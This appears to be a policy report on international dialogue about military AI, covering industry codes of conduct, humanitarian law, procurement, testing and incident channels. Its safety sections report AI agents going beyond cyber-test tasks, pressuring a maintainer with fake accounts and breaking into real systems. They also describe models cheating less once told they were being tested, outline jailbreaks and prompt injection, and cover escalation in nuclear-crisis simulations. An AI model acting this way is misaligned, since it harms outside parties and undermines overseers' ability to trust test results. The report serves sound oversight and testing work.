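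It also gives companies a stronger reason to want common rules. Anthropic lost business by keeping stricter limits than a competitor, like the supplier in the earlier example that retests its software while its rival does not. A common rule would have removed that disadvantage, and it would have come from governments, which the Pentagon says should make such decisions. Developers may therefore care more about the outcome of the talks than they did in 2025, but also be more nervous about being seen there. Trade associations offer one way around this problem. Four of them, including CCIA, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic, which let their members object without confronting the Pentagon individually.

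## What a dialogue could cover: rules of conduct for companies

Suppliers of military AI already have rules, such as usage policies and ethics principles, but each company writes its own and can change them at any time. Afina reports that participants in the 2025 regional consultations saw the lack of an authoritative framework for the private sector as a major challenge. Companies must decide for themselves which risks to look for, so their standards vary. Participants thought large, diversified technology companies often did some work on responsible development, while specialised defence companies might not do so systematically.

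A code of conduct would set out what states expect of a supplier when it designs, sells and updates a military system. Private security firms already have such a code. For military AI, the main UN project is still at an early stage.

### UNIDIR's proposed framework

UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched their Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain at the A Coruña summit in February 2026. They want it to give companies a common baseline and to show governments what responsible procurement and partnership with industry look like. According to UNIDIR, it will consist of voluntary principles and practical guidelines.

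The two organisations intend to ground the framework in international law and existing norms. They also plan to build on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the work of the First Committee and REAIM, and the human rights office's B-Tech project, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. A voluntary text can explain what existing legal duties mean for the people who choose training data or negotiate sales, though it cannot create new ones.

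UNIDIR wants governments, regional organisations, civil society, academics and companies to develop the text together. Contributors, including the three it has named (Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation), do not have to endorse the result or follow it. That makes it easier for a cautious company to join, but it also makes joining weak evidence of how a company will behave.

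The framework probably had no finished text at launch. In its February announcement, UNIDIR described the framework as if it already set out guidelines, but on the project's website it called the framework "proposed" and described its content in the future tense. UNIDIR updated the website in August, and on 28 October Khotcholava was still arguing that states need such a framework. UNIDIR has settled the framework's purpose, voluntary status and intended legal sources, but no draft appears to be public, so outsiders cannot yet see what any individual rule would require.

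The effect of any rules will depend heavily on their wording. Almost any supplier could claim to follow a rule that "systems should be reliable". A more specific rule could require the supplier to give the buyer error rates for each type of terrain where the buyer plans to use the system, and a list of the conditions the supplier has not tested. Compliance with this rule would be harder to claim, because the buyer could check whether it had received the list. However, companies are more likely to accept the vaguer rule, and drafters who seek wide support may gradually move towards it.

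### What due diligence would require of a targeting tool

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under them, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The principles cover companies of every size and sector, including those that sell to armed forces, but they are not a treaty. Under the principles, companies should also respect the standards of international humanitarian law in armed conflict.

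Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) stresses that human rights law applies in war and peace, and to both the development and use of AI. During hostilities, humanitarian law largely determines whether a killing was lawful, so not every death in war is a human rights violation. A supplier therefore has to consider both bodies of law.

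How much a company must do about a harm depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it, or is directly linked to it through a product that a customer misuses. To find out which of these applies, the company carries out human rights due diligence, in which it assesses possible harm, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and reports on them.

Suppose a ministry fighting a war in a densely populated region wants to become a new customer for the launcher-detection system described earlier. The supplier would first look at the ministry's past conduct and at where its officers plan to use the software. In the supplier's tests, the system mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for a launcher in open country, but one in 20 in towns. In a town with 2,000 lorries, officers would see about 100 false alerts, compared with 10 at the open-country rate. Under the Guiding Principles, companies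 that cannot deal with every risk at once should start with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right, and a mistaken strike would rank near the top.

Companies should also consult the people they might harm. The supplier cannot interview families who live under the drone's flight path, but it could ask humanitarian organisations and independent experts who know the region, for instance, what people there carry on their lorries.

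The supplier would then have to act, for example by retraining the model on local footage, setting a stricter threshold for towns and training the officers to expect false alerts. It could also sell the system only if the ministry agreed to keep it out of towns until new tests showed a lower error rate. If the ministry refused, the supplier would have to consider turning down the contract.

If the supplier hides the error rate and an officer who trusts the software kills someone by destroying a civilian lorry, the supplier has probably contributed to the death. If it disclosed the problem and the ministry ignored the agreed restriction, the supplier may be only directly linked to the harm. It should still use what influence it has, for example by withholding the next update. A supplier that keeps improving the system after repeated reports of misuse could come to share responsibility for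 the harm as a contributor.

On a closed military network, the supplier would have to rely on the customer's reports to track the results. A cloud provider has more control. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from its Azure cloud services in autumn 2025. Israel had reportedly used Azure to store intelligence, including intercepted Palestinian phone calls.

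The supplier should also publish an account of how it handles these risks, although it can leave out legitimately confidential information. If it contributed to harm, it should help provide a remedy. This requirement may be the weakest in practice, because the family of a lorry driver killed in a strike will rarely learn which software flagged the vehicle, and the supplier may not know about the strike.

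Human rights groups and the Guiding Principles differ somewhat on when a company must refuse or end a contract. Amnesty International USA holds that companies must not enter into or fulfil contracts if they cannot meaningfully prevent or mitigate the risk of abuses. Under the Guiding Principles, a company without enough influence over its customer should consider ending the relationship, weighing how severe the abuse is and whether leaving would itself do harm. Amnesty's rule is clearer and harder to evade, but it would be difficult to apply to a supplier of a country under invasion, where some misuse is always possible and a lack of defensive software could also lead to civilian deaths. A company might also argue that the customer would buy from a less careful competitor, which is sometimes true, but a supplier could use that argument to justify almost any sale.

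### How humanitarian law reaches companies

Companies are responsible for due diligence, whereas international humanitarian law places its main obligations on states and other parties to a conflict. Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that industry has no obligation to ensure that its products comply with this law. If a company sold a targeting system that no army could use lawfully, the state that used it would violate humanitarian law. The company might separately break its own country's export rules.

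Individual executives and engineers can be criminally liable for war crimes. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals for making mustard gas. Legal systems differ on whether prosecutors must prove only that a supplier knew about the crimes or also that the supplier meant to help. An engineer who honestly underestimates an error rate is far from meeting either standard, but a manager who continues to support a targeting system after learning that the customer uses it to attack civilians deliberately could be much closer.

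Companies can also become targets. Humanitarian law protects civilians and civilian property from direct attack, but a building can lose this protection depending on how an armed force uses it. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) describes all three as targets. Just Security is more cautious about Bahrain, because reports suggest the drone hit nearby and may have been aimed at something else.

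According to Iranian state television, the Revolutionary Guards attacked the centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. There is no public evidence that any armed force was using them. The United States buys cloud services from Amazon, but it generally requires contractors to keep its data inside the country or on its own bases. Other armed forces in the conflict might have used the centres.

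A data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Running a model that helps to choose targets would meet the first condition, while storing park rangers' personnel files would not. An attacker has to establish that both conditions are met before the strike. If Iran attacked to find out what the centres did, it did not meet this requirement. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

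A contract with an armed force does not by itself make a company's property a lawful target. The law scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept (2026) that a data centre supporting the Pentagon's joint cloud contract is a lawful target. That applies to buildings used for the Pentagon's work, not to every building the contractor owns. The distinction became important on 11 March, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of "legitimate targets". According to the website of the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the list named offices, data centres and research facilities of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM, Oracle and Palantir. The list is a statement of Iran's intentions, and Iran would have to justify an attack on each building separately.

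Lawyers disagree about buildings with both military and civilian uses. Suppose an air force uses half of a data centre's servers and a hospital uses the other half. The United States and Israel would treat the whole building as a military objective, so the attacker would not have to count damage to the hospital's servers as civilian damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must weigh that damage against the military advantage. On both views, the attacker must take account of people in or near the building, and of patients who would foreseeably die if the hospital lost its records.

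Employees are civilians and lose their protection from attack only while they directly participate in hostilities. Writing general-purpose code in an office far from the war would not normally count as direct participation. Protection is much less certain for an engineer who adjusts a targeting system for a particular strike during the operation. UNIDIR expects that dependence on suppliers could bring more civilian technicians to the battlefield. Their employers should at least tell them how this might affect their legal status.

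A code of conduct could address some of these dangers. States must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from attack, for instance by keeping military work out of data centres that serve banks and hospitals. But the cloud company often decides which servers do which work, so a state may need its help to keep military and civilian work apart. UNIDIR recommends that states and suppliers clarify who is responsible for such precautions, and that technology companies assess wartime risks, as large arms makers may already do. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, also wants data-centre operators to take precautions, and argues that data centres should never be lawful targets, which would require changing the law as most states understand it.

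### Lawful by design

Many states now want suppliers to think about humanitarian law while designing a system. GC REAIM, the expert commission attached to the summits, calls its version "responsibility by design", which means that developers should build in ethical and legal compliance from the earliest stage. Bruun and Goussac find that it is still unsettled what "lawful by design" means in practice. It could mean translating legal rules into code, carrying out legal reviews during design, or holding companies to agreed standards.

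A system's design can make lawful use easier or much harder, and can make some mistakes less likely. Engineers could build the launcher-detection system so that it proposes targets only inside an area that an officer has marked, and stops when the officer's time limit runs out. They could show the officer the image behind each alert and the software's confidence in it, and train the system on the civilian vehicles that people in the region actually drive. Sari and Evans warn that if operators do not know which factors a system considered, they cannot satisfy themselves that relying on its output would be lawful.

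Designers cannot settle other legal questions in advance, because the answers depend on the circumstances of each attack. Even if the software correctly recognises a launcher beside a crowded market, whether a strike is lawful depends partly on how many civilians it would probably kill and how much military advantage the officer expects from it at that moment. Sari and Evans give the example of the duty to warn civilians before an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit a warning. The warning must be "effective", but the law does not define the term, because what works in a village at noon may be useless in a city at night.

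Governments also interpret the law differently. A company that sells a strike-planning tool to both the United States and a country that follows the Red Cross view of mixed-use buildings would need two ways of estimating civilian damage. Its engineers cannot decide which interpretation is right, so each customer has to tell them which one to use.

Bruun and Goussac object mainly that the phrase makes compliance sound like an engineering problem that a supplier can solve. A ministry might then accept the supplier's assurances and check less itself, although it would still be responsible for what its forces did. They cite no case of this happening and are warning about where the policy debate could lead. The warning is plausible, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a target may well look less carefully if the manufacturer has promised that the system is lawful.

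Much of Britain's military AI starts with companies, not with a requirement from the defence ministry. Sari and Evans argue that the ministry could therefore have to choose between an expensive redesign and using a system that may be unlawful if legal questions are left until later. In the ministry's main guidance on dependable AI, the section on law and ethics has almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions but only three on legal ones. Sari and Evans want the ministry to work out what the law requires of its AI systems and explain this to companies early.

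This is compatible with Bruun and Goussac's warning. Government lawyers can set the legal requirements, company engineers can design systems to meet them, and the government can check the result. Bruun and Goussac also favour close cooperation, provided states keep their own capacity to verify suppliers' claims.

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires each state party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the protocol does not define "new", so it is unclear which software updates require another review. Some decision-support systems may also fall outside the article because they are not weapons, means or methods of warfare. A code for companies could partly fill these gaps. Suppliers could promise to give reviewers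 the documents they need for any system used in targeting, and to tell them whenever an update significantly changes the system's behaviour.

### Procurement

The most direct way to give a voluntary rule some force is to write it into a contract. Goussac and Boulanin recommend starting before the ministry invites bids, when officials can still turn a general principle into a contract requirement that testers can measure. Safeguards are difficult to add once a company has designed the product. The table follows one hypothetical rule through a purchase.

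| Stage | What the document might require |
|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Suppliers explain the known limits of their systems to customers |
| Invitation to bid | Bidders list the terrain, weather and vehicle types they have tested, with error rates for each |
| Contract | The supplier updates the list with every release; the ministry can withhold payment if it does not |
| Acceptance | The ministry's testers check some of the figures before officers use the release |

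The last stage is easy to neglect, but without it the supplier may provide whatever figures make its product look good. Goussac and Boulanin therefore want buyers to have their own testers or access to trusted outside ones, and to settle who is responsible for each purchasing decision. Customers would thus do much of the work of making a code for companies effective.

Pressure to buy quickly makes this harder. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using a procedure that bypassed much of the usual procurement regulation. Its policy on autonomous weapons still required rigorous testing and senior officials' approval. Goussac and Boulanin find no public explanation of how officials were to combine these requirements with the faster procurement.

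Ukraine's approach is faster still. Its military units can buy directly from Brave1 Market, an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and ground robots. Companies reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review before they can sell there, though few details are public. Such a marketplace could be a convenient place to apply a code of conduct. If the organisers made compliance a condition of entry, each unit would benefit without negotiating its own terms. However, the Ukrainian government has made clear that it does not want regulation to slow military innovation.

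UNIDIR ran a tabletop exercise at each of the five regional consultations in 2025 to explore what buyers might ask for. Participants worked through a fictional scenario that followed AI systems from design and purchase to use and review. They had to decide which assurances mattered most for an electronic-warfare system, a swarm of surveillance drones and a decision-support system. An assurance here means evidence that a product meets a particular requirement. UNIDIR collected the answers to compare priorities across regions and types of system.

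Afina reports that the exercise reinforced the importance of design choices, user interfaces, documentation and guidelines for responsible procurement. Comparing three systems was sensible, because buyers of surveillance swarms and buyers of targeting software have different concerns, and a single checklist would probably suit neither. But workshop participants do not have to pay for the assurances they choose. A ministry with a fixed budget and a war on its border might give up some of them to get its drones a month earlier.

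Smaller states could benefit most from a common list of expectations. Participants in the consultations wanted an international guideline because some governments have few resources to assess a supplier's claims independently. A defence ministry with few procurement lawyers could copy clauses on test results, data sources and maintenance from such a guideline instead of drafting its own. It might still lack the bargaining power to insist on them unless several small buyers demanded them together.

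Goussac and Boulanin also want states to discuss procurement in the international talks. Officials could compare model contract clauses without revealing which systems they own or how well those systems work. Companies could explain which clauses they can meet and what each would cost, although they would have an incentive to exaggerate the cost.

### Where the buyer does not ask

A voluntary code is most needed when a company's customer does not care about it. Its effect then depends partly on whether the company can follow each rule without the customer's help. A company can keep proper records of its training data, tests and known faults without anyone's permission. It cannot track how officers use its system unless the customer gives it access or sends reports. It can refuse to sell to a customer that is likely to misuse the product, but it will lose the revenue.

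A buyer may get proper documentation for a product because other buyers demand it. Suppose documenting a product properly costs a supplier $2 million, and each contract brings a profit of $500,000 before that cost. If only three customers insist on the documents, their contracts bring in $1.5 million, which does not cover the cost. If five insist, their contracts bring in $2.5 million, and the supplier comes out $500,000 ahead. The supplier can then give the documents to a sixth customer that never asked for them at almost no extra cost. A common code makes this more likely because the five customers would all want the same documents.

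This works for documents and for safeguards that the supplier builds into every copy, but less well for precautions the supplier must repeat for each customer, such as local tests or training for officers. A supplier under pressure to deliver will be tempted to skip these precautions when the customer shows no interest in them, as in the earlier example of the two companies that stop retesting their updates.

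A code could also influence people other than the buyer. Employees could cite it when they object to a project, and investors could ask whether a company follows it before investing. Some participants in the consultations thought that openness about responsible practices could in time become a market expectation. In a civil case, a judge might consult the code to decide whether a supplier had taken reasonable care. All of this is speculative for military AI, where secrecy often keeps employees, investors and courts from learning what happened.

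Companies may also advertise their support for a code without changing much. UNIDIR could make this harder by asking each company to publish a yearly statement of which rules it follows, which it does not, and why. In many countries, investors or regulators can take action against a company that makes false public statements, so even a voluntary statement would carry some legal risk. But some companies would probably refuse to sign up on those terms.

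Rules are hardest for a company to follow when the buyer objects to them. The Pentagon now insists that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. An American supplier could not accept such a contract and also follow a code that required it to prohibit some lawful uses. It could still document its tests, disclose known faults and keep military work away from hospital servers. The large American suppliers are therefore more likely to accept a code on information and precautions than one that restricts how armed forces use the product. But an army that uses a well-documented system recklessly can still kill civilians. Preventing that is mainly a task for governments, through their own laws and orders or through rules they agree with one another.

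## What a dialogue could cover: safety, testing and incidents

A supplier can follow every rule in a code of conduct and still deliver a system that fails in ways the supplier did not expect. Developers can tell governments a lot about how AI systems fail and how to test them. States can discuss these subjects without first agreeing whether to ban or limit any weapon. Even the United States, which stayed away from the June 2026 exchange in Geneva, agreed with China three months later to set up a channel for AI incidents.

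### Failures that matter in military use

AI systems often do much worse in conditions that their training data did not cover, as in the earlier example of launcher-detection software in snow. Broad training data does not fully solve the problem, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. If engineers test and adjust a system only in temperate Europe, they may gradually improve its performance there and worsen it in other places that the training data covered. Its test scores would keep rising, so the supplier might not notice the problem before a customer used the system in the tropics.

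Operators can also trust AI output too readily. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces started planning a response. The report was false, and its author had used AI (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had generated the report with a large language model, and US forces prepared to intercept the ship. People made every decision, and no autonomous weapon was involved. A single case from unnamed sources cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that a model's error can lead to military preparations once it appears in an official report.

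People also sometimes blame AI too readily. In late February 2026, an American missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Critics suspected AI because US forces had reportedly used it to select targets on a large scale. Former officials and other sources disagreed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found two main failures: officers had missed an analyst's note that the building was a school, and their computer systems did not exchange data. Replacing the AI model would not have fixed either problem.

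An enemy may also manipulate a system through its inputs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Another method, indirect prompt injection, hides instructions in material that the model will read. SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* notes that attackers can use this method to make AI assistants leak private information. In war, an enemy could plant such instructions in documents that it expects an intelligence analyst's software to summarise.

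The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a way past the safeguards of every system it examined for a December 2025 report. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, its testers needed several hours to find a general jailbreak for a newer model, compared with minutes for the previous generation. That is a large improvement, but several hours' work would not deter an intelligence service with months to prepare. The tests also provide little evidence about products on closed military networks, which outsiders would find harder to reach.

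AI agents can also take actions that nobody asked for. In July 2026 AISI discovered that this had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the internet connected and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm.

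To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran the model in simulated copies of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The task was to hack, so the failure rate of 9 in 43 cannot be applied to an agent that schedules supply convoys. It is more relevant to offensive cyber operations, where an armed force may want the same safeguards turned off.

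### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to field performance if the model behaves differently when it sees signs of being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends. The figure does not show whether this changed the model's behaviour.

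Anthropic's reviewers examine a model's internal activity and judge whether recognising a test shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that they found this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. This matters to a buyer because a model that behaves better when observed is a much bigger problem than one that only remarks on the test.

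*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which two Anthropic models were given a task that tempted them to cheat, then given it again with an added line stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. If a military agent behaved the same way, a ministry whose tests looked like tests would see 7 forbidden shortcuts in 100 tasks, but its forces might then see 34 in the same number of real tasks.

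This applies to the general-purpose model that the supplier built in to write summaries and answer questions, but not to a simple image classifier like the one in the launcher example, which does not reason about why it is receiving an image.

### Nuclear crises played by frontier models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a widely reported simulation that tested how models handle a crisis between nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 games. Each model met each rival six times and a copy of itself once. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one and notified only the side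 whose move it had changed.

The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, while Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

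Critics mostly dispute how to interpret the games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the games provide data about language models but not about how people would handle a crisis, a limit Payne also recognises. They suspect that the models escalate because much published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve, but little covers accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. They also report tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. This is higher than any single model's rate in the table, presumably because it counts a game if either side used tactical nuclear weapons.

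League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer another explanation. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the game gave one side the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other simulations, in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemate was common.

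These games are weak evidence of what a deployed system would do, because the models are no longer the latest and they played national leaders, a role no government says it would give to AI. The evidence that models are sensitive to framing is more useful to a buyer. If a deadline or a stated goal can change a model's choices this much, two staff officers who describe the same crisis differently may get opposite advice. A developer could test for that before an armed force uses the model in planning.

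### Measures from the 2023 workshop

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures for general-purpose models. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* by Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, listed six measures and argued that many would need to involve people outside government, because private companies build most of the models. One of the six, marking AI-generated content, has little to do with military testing. Governments and companies have since tried versions of the other five.

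| Measure discussed in 2023 | Examples since then |
|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents |
| Sharing information about incidents | Anthropic and AISI published accounts of intrusions during tests in 2026 |
| Documents describing a model and its limits | Anthropic publishes system cards with test results for new models |
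| Joint red-teaming and tabletop exercises | AISI tests companies' models before release; UNIDIR ran tabletop exercises on procurement in 2025 |
| Sharing datasets and tests | AISI released some of its testing software and agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart |

Most of this work concerns civilian models or was not designed for armed forces. A dialogue on military AI could adapt it instead of starting again, though military secrecy makes each measure harder to carry out.

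### Shared test methods

A shared testing method would set out how to run a test, how often to repeat it and how to report the result. Each government could then apply it to its own systems with its own data. Companies would supply test designs, scoring software and what they have learned about when test results are misleading. Ministries could use the method to compare suppliers, and a small state could adopt it without having to develop its own.

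A supplier that reports finding no failures should also report how many test runs it did, because a small number of runs can miss even frequent failures. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. If that was its true rate and the runs were independent, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Rare failures take far more runs to detect. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. An armed force that gave such an agent 1,000 tasks a day could still face up to about ten failures daily.

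States can also contribute to testing. The best way to prevent a model from recognising a test is to make the test resemble real work, and a defence ministry has records of such work. It could keep those records secret by running the test on its own network, using a method the company helped design.

If the test questions become public, developers can train models to answer them, and an enemy can see which conditions nobody has tested. Participants would do better to share their testing methods and keep the questions private. They would also need rules for isolating the tests. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests until the July incident.

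Some of this cooperation has begun among allies. AISI announced an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. SIPRI's report on civilian AI recommends that governments build national testing facilities, that international organisations help them pool resources, and that companies create safer conditions for outside evaluators. Rival armed forces are unlikely to pool much, but they could still agree on what a test report should contain.

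### Disclosing known limits to military buyers

Developers already publish some of what they know in system cards, but they write these mainly for the public and civilian customers, so a ministry would need more. For a model inside a decision-support system, the developer could disclose how often its testers got past the safeguards, how the model's advice changes under a deadline, and how its behaviour changes when a prompt mentions a test. The defence-technology company that builds the final product would need the same information, since the ministry often has no contract with the developer.

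Officials could then limit how the model is used. If the developer reports that hidden instructions in documents can mislead the model, the ministry could let the model summarise captured files but block it from sending messages or changing records while it does so. If the model's advice depends heavily on how a question is worded, officers could ask each question in several ways before relying on an answer.

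A full list of weaknesses also helps attackers. A developer could tell every buyer which kinds of attack work and give working examples only to the ministry's testers. It may still hesitate to give a foreign government even that much, and its home government may forbid the disclosure. Participants in a dialogue among many states could agree on the headings of such a list without exchanging its contents.

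Buyers also need some assurance that the company has not left out the worst results. Outside review can help if the reviewer is independent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, assessed part of an internal Anthropic report. The reviewers worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. A ministry deciding whether to trust a model with intelligence work should want reviewers who can run their own tests and publish or brief officials without the company's permission.

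### Reporting incidents

Nobody outside an armed force can currently count its AI failures. Public databases depend on what journalists find. The OECD's monitor recorded press stories about unmanned boats as background information because the articles described no harm (*Deployment of AI-Powered Autonomous Vessels to Track Chinese Ghost Fleets*, 2026). The false report about the Chinese ship became public only because people spoke to journalists several months later.

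A company's report would state which version failed, under what conditions, and whether other customers use the same version. A ministry that received it could suspend a function, check its own records and warn allies. The main obstacle is that a report may reveal how a particular army uses the product. Companies could remove the customer's name and location, but if only two armies use a system in the desert, others would soon work out which one had a failure caused by sand. Companies also fear lawsuits and lost sales. They are more likely to report early if states promise not to use the first notice against them, except where they concealed something.

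### An intrusion during a test

An incident can also cross a border before anyone has sold or deployed the model. Anthropic disclosed four cases in 2026 in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) states that the company notified all affected parties.

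Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four cases but missed an intrusion from January. Anthropic discovered that one in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. For about seven months, Anthropic did not know about the January intrusion and so could not have told anyone about it, even if an agreement had required it to.

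Suppose something similar happens between rival countries. A developer in country A tests a new model, which escapes the simulation and breaks into a port's network in country B. The model copies some passwords while looking for the file that its task described. The table compares two versions of what happens next, with invented dates.

| Day | Without an agreed channel | With an agreed channel |
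|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model enters the port's network. Nobody notices. | The same |
| 4 | The port's staff find the intrusion, trace it to a data centre in A and tell B's cyber agency. | The same |
| 5 | The agency suspects A's intelligence service and warns B's armed forces. | The agency also asks A whether a test could explain the intrusion, and gives the times and network addresses. |
| 7 | B accuses A in public. A's government knows of no operation and denies it. | A's government passes the details to its developers. One finds the test and stops it. |
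| 9 | B prepares a cyberattack in return. | A sends B a short explanation and the relevant part of the log. |
| 60 | The developer finds the intrusion in a routine search and tells the port and its own government. | The port has already changed its passwords and fixed the weakness. |

B's question makes the biggest difference. In the first version, the developer has to search millions of records without knowing there is anything to find. In the second, it has a time and an address, and may need only a few hours. A channel used only to admit incidents would have been useless until day 60. The developer deals only with its own government, so it doesn't need to be part of the channel, but that government has to know whom to call at each developer and be able to get an answer on a weekend.

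B has good reason to doubt the explanation, because A's intelligence service could pass off a real operation as a test. The log helps somewhat, because B can check whether the commands match the traces on the port's computers and whether the model was searching for a file that exists only in the developer's test. A capable service could forge such a log, but it would have to do so quickly and match evidence it had not seen. An outside evaluator with access to the developer's original records could give B some more confidence.

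Both sides would also give up some secrecy in the exchange. The log would show how the model got in, which other attackers could copy, and B's question would reveal how well its agency detects intrusions. The two governments could agree to send a brief notice first, with the time, the network affected and whether the activity has stopped. Technical details could follow once the port has closed the security gap.

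### The US–China channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, US officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' later statements. The White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese text has almost the same wording but uses "AI".

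Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes both steps as confidence-building measures. They do not restrain either country's AI development and have no means of enforcement or verification. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI. They want the two governments to get used to talking before an emergency.

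Progress since then is hard to judge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said that each country should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident.

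"Serious" needs a definition that engineers can apply without a meeting. If it meant damage, AISI's July incident, which harmed nobody, would not count. Unauthorised entry into a computer system in the other country would be a clearer test, although it might produce many minor alerts. The governments also have to decide where to send military cases. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might be the right route for a case such as a false intelligence report about a ship.

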